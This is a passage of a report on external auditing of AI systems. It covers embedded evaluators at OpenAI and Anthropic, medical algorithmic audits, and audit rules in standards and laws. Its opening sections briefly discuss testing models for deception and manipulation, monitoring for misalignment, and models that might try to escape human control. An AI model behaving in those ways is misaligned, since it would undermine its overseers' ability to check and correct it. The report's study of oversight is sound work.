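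Outside evaluators at OpenAI can see material such as source code, training data and saved versions of unfinished models, but only as far as each assessment requires. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to review OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that it falls short of the promise, but is glad that OpenAI voluntarily let in credible evaluators.

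The companies keep the most control over **publication**. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*), but it can require METR to remove confidential information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and describe which important evidence was missing.

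OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research has similar terms. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Under a further restriction, Apollo Research can publish information from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo Research can say so.

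That rule could protect employees from careless quotation and the public from rumours. It also gives the company some control over evidence that might embarrass it. Raji and colleagues describe a study of how the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers monitored factories. Its audits missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. OpenAI's rule is milder, since the evaluator hears the unwelcome remark and can at least report that OpenAI would not confirm it.

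### Has embedding produced candid reports?

METR's reports on Anthropic, which are critical of the company, are the best test so far of whether audits by outsiders work better. In October 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (its models pursuing aims nobody intended) was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

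In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

These findings show that METR was willing to criticize Anthropic. They also show why access matters, because someone who read only the public report would have thought better of Anthropic's monitoring. But readers have to trust METR on much of this, and they cannot know what it might have written about a company whose cooperation it did not need.

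Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to withdraw because of conflicts of interest, and that it also has too few staff for the job. The essay came out before METR's October and November reports, whose bluntness is some evidence against its argument. However, the studies of supplier audits give some support to the worry about familiarity, and sharing an office makes familiarity likely.

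Another problem is that, as Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) concedes, there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies don't make the kind of standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. If so, METR's conclusions are closer to expert judgement than to an audit in the ordinary sense. That makes the redactions a more serious problem, since other experts can't work through the same evidence and challenge METR's judgement.

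Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison describes the evaluators' access better than their authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor, but Gyges points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

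## Where has the framework been used, and what do standards and laws require?

Researchers have cited "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" far more often than anyone has reported using its framework, SMACTR. Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, counted 795 citations as of April 2026, though a citation can be a passing mention. No company, including Google, appears to have published a SMACTR audit of its own products, but some may have used the framework privately. Most public evidence of its use comes from medicine, where researchers have adapted its five stages and at least one hospital group has tried them on products it might rely on.

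### An audit that a hospital can run

The clearest adaptation is *The medical algorithmic audit* by Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), who thank Raji for her comments on it. They were worried about medical AI that does well on average for the wrong reasons. One model learned to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays partly by detecting chest drains, which doctors insert to treat the condition. It was therefore worse at finding patients who had not yet been treated, with an AUC of 0.77 for X-rays without a drain and 0.94 for those with one. (AUC is the chance that a model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so 0.5 is guessing.)

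The medical version keeps SMACTR's five stages but no longer assumes that the auditors work for the company that built the system. Liu and colleagues give separate tasks to developers, who can retrain a model, and to users such as hospital staff, who can't. Users can still have a doctor check the output, stop using the tool for certain patients, or withdraw it altogether.

This partly solves the problem of enforcement, since a hospital doesn't have to persuade a product team. ISO would call an audit by a customer a second-party audit. The hospital pays the company rather than being paid by it, so it has less reason to please the company. But it may have other reasons to want a good result if it bought the tool to clear a backlog.

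The auditors also judge the tool by a different standard. At the scoping stage, they set out its intended use and its intended impact on patients, whereas auditors using SMACTR start from a company's AI principles. Liu and colleagues think this is possible because medical AI projects already share the aims of improving health and distributing care fairly. A hospital can define the intended impact itself, although the developer still defines the intended use. The medical version loses SMACTR's separate social impact assessment and its ethical review with outside experts and marginalised groups.

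In the medical FMEA, auditors can also score how easily staff would catch each failure in time. They combine this score with those for severity and frequency into a "risk priority number". This number does not measure how safe the tool is, and Liu and colleagues warn against using it to set a pass mark.

They also implicitly disagree with part of the 2020 paper's case for internal auditors. They give low priority to access to the complete training data, because a model's errors on that data often have little to do with its errors in use. They think auditors can get most of the benefit of direct access to a model by running new cases through it, if those auditors also have a good description of the data. That seems right for a hospital that wants to know where a finished tool fails, but someone who has to find the cause and repair it will need more access.

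The auditors start testing by going through the model's known errors one by one to look for a pattern. They then compare its performance across groups of patients and types of case, and try inputs chosen to make it fail. In the reflection stage, they decide what to do about the results. Liu and colleagues suggest agreeing in advance on a minimum performance level below which the hospital withdraws the tool at once. They also point out that a milder remedy, excluding the patients for whom the tool works badly, may give those patients worse care.

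### What an audit found in a hip-fracture model

Liu and colleagues illustrate their method with an audit published alongside their paper. That audit, *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), examined a model that detects hip fractures on X-rays. The developers had trained it on 45,786 images from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. On 400 other images from the same hospital, half of them showing fractures, the model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm.

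The ordinary subgroup tests found nothing alarming. A radiologist then looked at every error and noticed that several involved unusual bones. The team went back through the images and found six cases of severe deformity or Paget's disease, a disorder that disrupts the renewal of bone. The model got half of these wrong, compared with 2.5% of all the images. It also missed one badly displaced fracture that a doctor would easily have seen.

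Three errors in six cases is very thin evidence, and Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say the audit was meant to discover possible faults, not to establish them statistically. The audit did identify what to test next. Liu and colleagues suggest monitoring such cases and, if the weakness is confirmed, changing the tool's intended use to exclude them.

The researchers found a more serious fault when they ran the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University Medical Center in California. The AUC hardly changed, at 0.980, but the model missed 10 of the 40 fractures. Its sensitivity, the share of fractures it detects, fell from 95.5% to 75.0%, which the researchers considered clinically unusable. The model still ranked the images well, but the threshold score for reporting a fracture, chosen in Adelaide, was too high for Stanford. With a much lower threshold, the model caught about 97% of the fractures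 but raised more false alarms.

Testing a model at a second hospital is good practice with or without SMACTR, although only about a third of comparable studies had done it. So the framework shouldn't get credit for the Stanford result. The audit itself added the finding about abnormal bones and a written analysis of how the tool could fail in a clinic.

This was also a first-party audit. Lauren Oakden-Rayner helped to develop the model, carried out the audit and co-wrote the medical framework. The team published the audit documents, including the full FMEA, which shows that developers can examine their own work candidly and in public. But the team had less to lose than a company preparing to launch a product, because its members were mostly university researchers, the study had no funder, and the model was not yet in clinical use.

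### Birmingham

*The Medical Algorithmic Audit* (Kale, Liu and Denniston, 2022) sets out a plan to audit DERM, a tool made by the company Skin Analytics. University Hospitals Birmingham, a large group of public hospitals in England, was already using DERM to sort patients with suspected skin cancer. The plan followed the five stages, with clinical teams and developers working together. It also included interviews with the people involved, to find out whether the audit helped them detect and report safety problems and whether it fitted the hospitals' existing checks.

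Those interviews would be valuable because almost nothing is known about how the framework works in routine use. The Birmingham team applied it to DERM, a skin cancer triage tool, according to the GSTT CSC staff profile *Sonam Vadera*, but no results of that audit appear to have been published.

The published figures on DERM in Birmingham come from its maker's own monitoring. *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology* covers Birmingham and a second English hospital trust, and reports that DERM performed at or above the expected level for every type of cancerous and precancerous lesion. A commentary on the study objects that DERM assessed only 10,925 of 14,500 cases. The study listed possible reasons for leaving out the other 24.7% but did not say how many cases each accounted for. If doctors tended to keep ambiguous cases away from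 DERM, its results would look better than they should. A hospital's own audit could settle this, since the hospital has the excluded patients' records.

The Birmingham team, including the radiologist Sonam Vadera, used old X-rays to apply the medical audit framework to ChestLink, a product of the Lithuanian company Oxipit. ChestLink writes reports, without a radiologist, on chest X-rays that it rates as normal with high confidence. According to AuntMinnie's *Study validates commercial AI for autonomous chest x-ray reporting*, a preview of a conference talk, clinicians had judged 37,048 of the X-rays to be normal, and ChestLink cleared 9,821 of these. It also called 426 X-rays normal when the clinician had reported an abnormality. The team considered 15 of those disagreements clinically significant.

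The audit seems to have made the hospitals more careful. In *Dr. Aditya Kale*, an interview on the website of ChestLink's vendor, Oxipit, Kale, the hospitals' "Medical Algorithmic Audit Lead", was impressed by ChestLink but thought that full deployment "might be a step too far at this point". Kale wanted to run it in the background first, without letting it affect patients. It is a good sign that the Birmingham hospitals have an audit lead and that Oxipit published Kale's reservation.

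Few hospitals could easily copy this. In HTN's *The multidisciplinary team approach has always been valued in healthcare*, Vadera explained that Birmingham had a dedicated team for introducing digital tools, while many hospitals left the work to clinicians with little time for it. She said the team had applied the framework to "a couple of tools" and would publish the work later so that other hospitals could use the same method.

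### How far practice has followed

Most radiologists who monitor AI seem to do something simpler. For *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, Chow, Lee and Wu (2025) interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States in the spring of 2024. Most of the radiologists' AI projects had not yet reached full clinical use. They usually monitored a tool by going back and comparing its output with the radiologist's report by hand. Others sent out surveys or asked colleagues to flag odd cases, but colleagues often didn't, because it added to their work. Some vendors had no clear process to offer.

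Chow and colleagues describe both SMACTR and its medical version in their introduction, but neither appears among the current practices they found. The sample is small, and the interviewer, who worked for a radiology AI company, already knew nine of the participants. However, the researchers picked people with experience of AI or an interest in it, so if these radiologists weren't using the framework, the average department probably wasn't either.

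*Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a later review by Rebocho, Marques and colleagues (2026), suggests that the ideas have spread further than the practice. They examined 66 documents published between 2022 and early 2026, 17 of which dealt with audits. The audit procedure they describe has the same five steps, followed by a report and a plan for the next audit. But they found no agreed guidance on which roles an audit team needs, and no formal rule on how often to do internal or external audits. The field had still not settled who should conduct the audit, a question Liu and colleagues had left open four years earlier, beyond preferring that developers and users do it together.

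### Did the framework influence any standards?

In 2021, NIST asked the public for information to help it write a risk management framework for AI, and someone submitted "Closing the AI Accountability Gap" (Raji et al., 2020). NIST's website still has the submitted copy, but the submission does not show that NIST relied on the paper.

NIST's voluntary framework, published in January 2023, recommends that regular assessments involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not the system's front-line developers, or both. This is close to the 2020 paper's position, but the resemblance is weak evidence that the paper influenced NIST. Separating checkers from builders is a much older idea, which Raji and colleagues took from other industries.

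ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI published in 2023, requires organisations to conduct internal audits of their AI management systems at planned intervals and to choose objective and impartial auditors. This requirement need not have come from SMACTR, since ISO's standards for quality management and information security contain the same one. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit checks whether an organisation has suitable policies and procedures and follows them, whereas SMACTR examines a particular product. A company could therefore pass an ISO/IEC 42001 audit and still sell a smile detector that works poorly for autistic customers.

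### Who must audit under the law?

The European Union's AI Act lets many companies assess themselves. The Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and treats most systems built for them as high-risk. For nearly all of these systems, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) follows a procedure called **internal control**. It checks its own quality management, technical documentation and development process against the Act, and no outsider has to confirm the result. This resembles the internal audit that Raji and colleagues proposed, except that the law sets the requirements instead of the company.

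Other high-risk systems need an assessment by a **notified body**, an organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products. Providers of certain biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, must use one unless they have fully applied recognised technical standards. AI medical devices also need this assessment, as Rebocho and colleagues explain. The provider normally chooses and pays the notified body, an arrangement that did badly in the evidence from other industries. But a notified body can keep a product off the market by refusing a certificate, which neither SMACTR's auditors nor METR can do.

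The Act originally scheduled most of its rules for high-risk AI to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

The EU's Digital Services Act has stricter rules on outside audits. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers the company's duties under the Act, including how the company assesses and reduces the risks from its recommendation algorithms. By the contractual definition this is a second-party audit, but the law limits the company's influence over the auditor. The auditor's fee can't depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor also can't sell the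 company other services related to the audited matters in the year before or after the audit.

The platform must give the auditors access to relevant data and premises. It then has a month to adopt their recommendations or explain why it won't, and it must later publish the report, though it may remove confidential information. These rules cover most of the choices that Raji and her co-authors said in 2022 make up an audit system, but the platform can still pick its auditor.

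New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, is much narrower. An employer may use an automated hiring tool covered by the law only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor must not have helped to build or use the tool, and must have no job with the employer or vendor and no financial interest in either. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities, or how often it gives them high scores. The employer must publish a summary of the audit, but the law sets no level of disparity at which the tool fails.

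For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that employers must give to applicants. The law applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell whether an employer with no published audit has no such tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover its tools, or is ignoring the law.

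In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, a review of the New York City department that enforces the law. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in two years. It had also reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.
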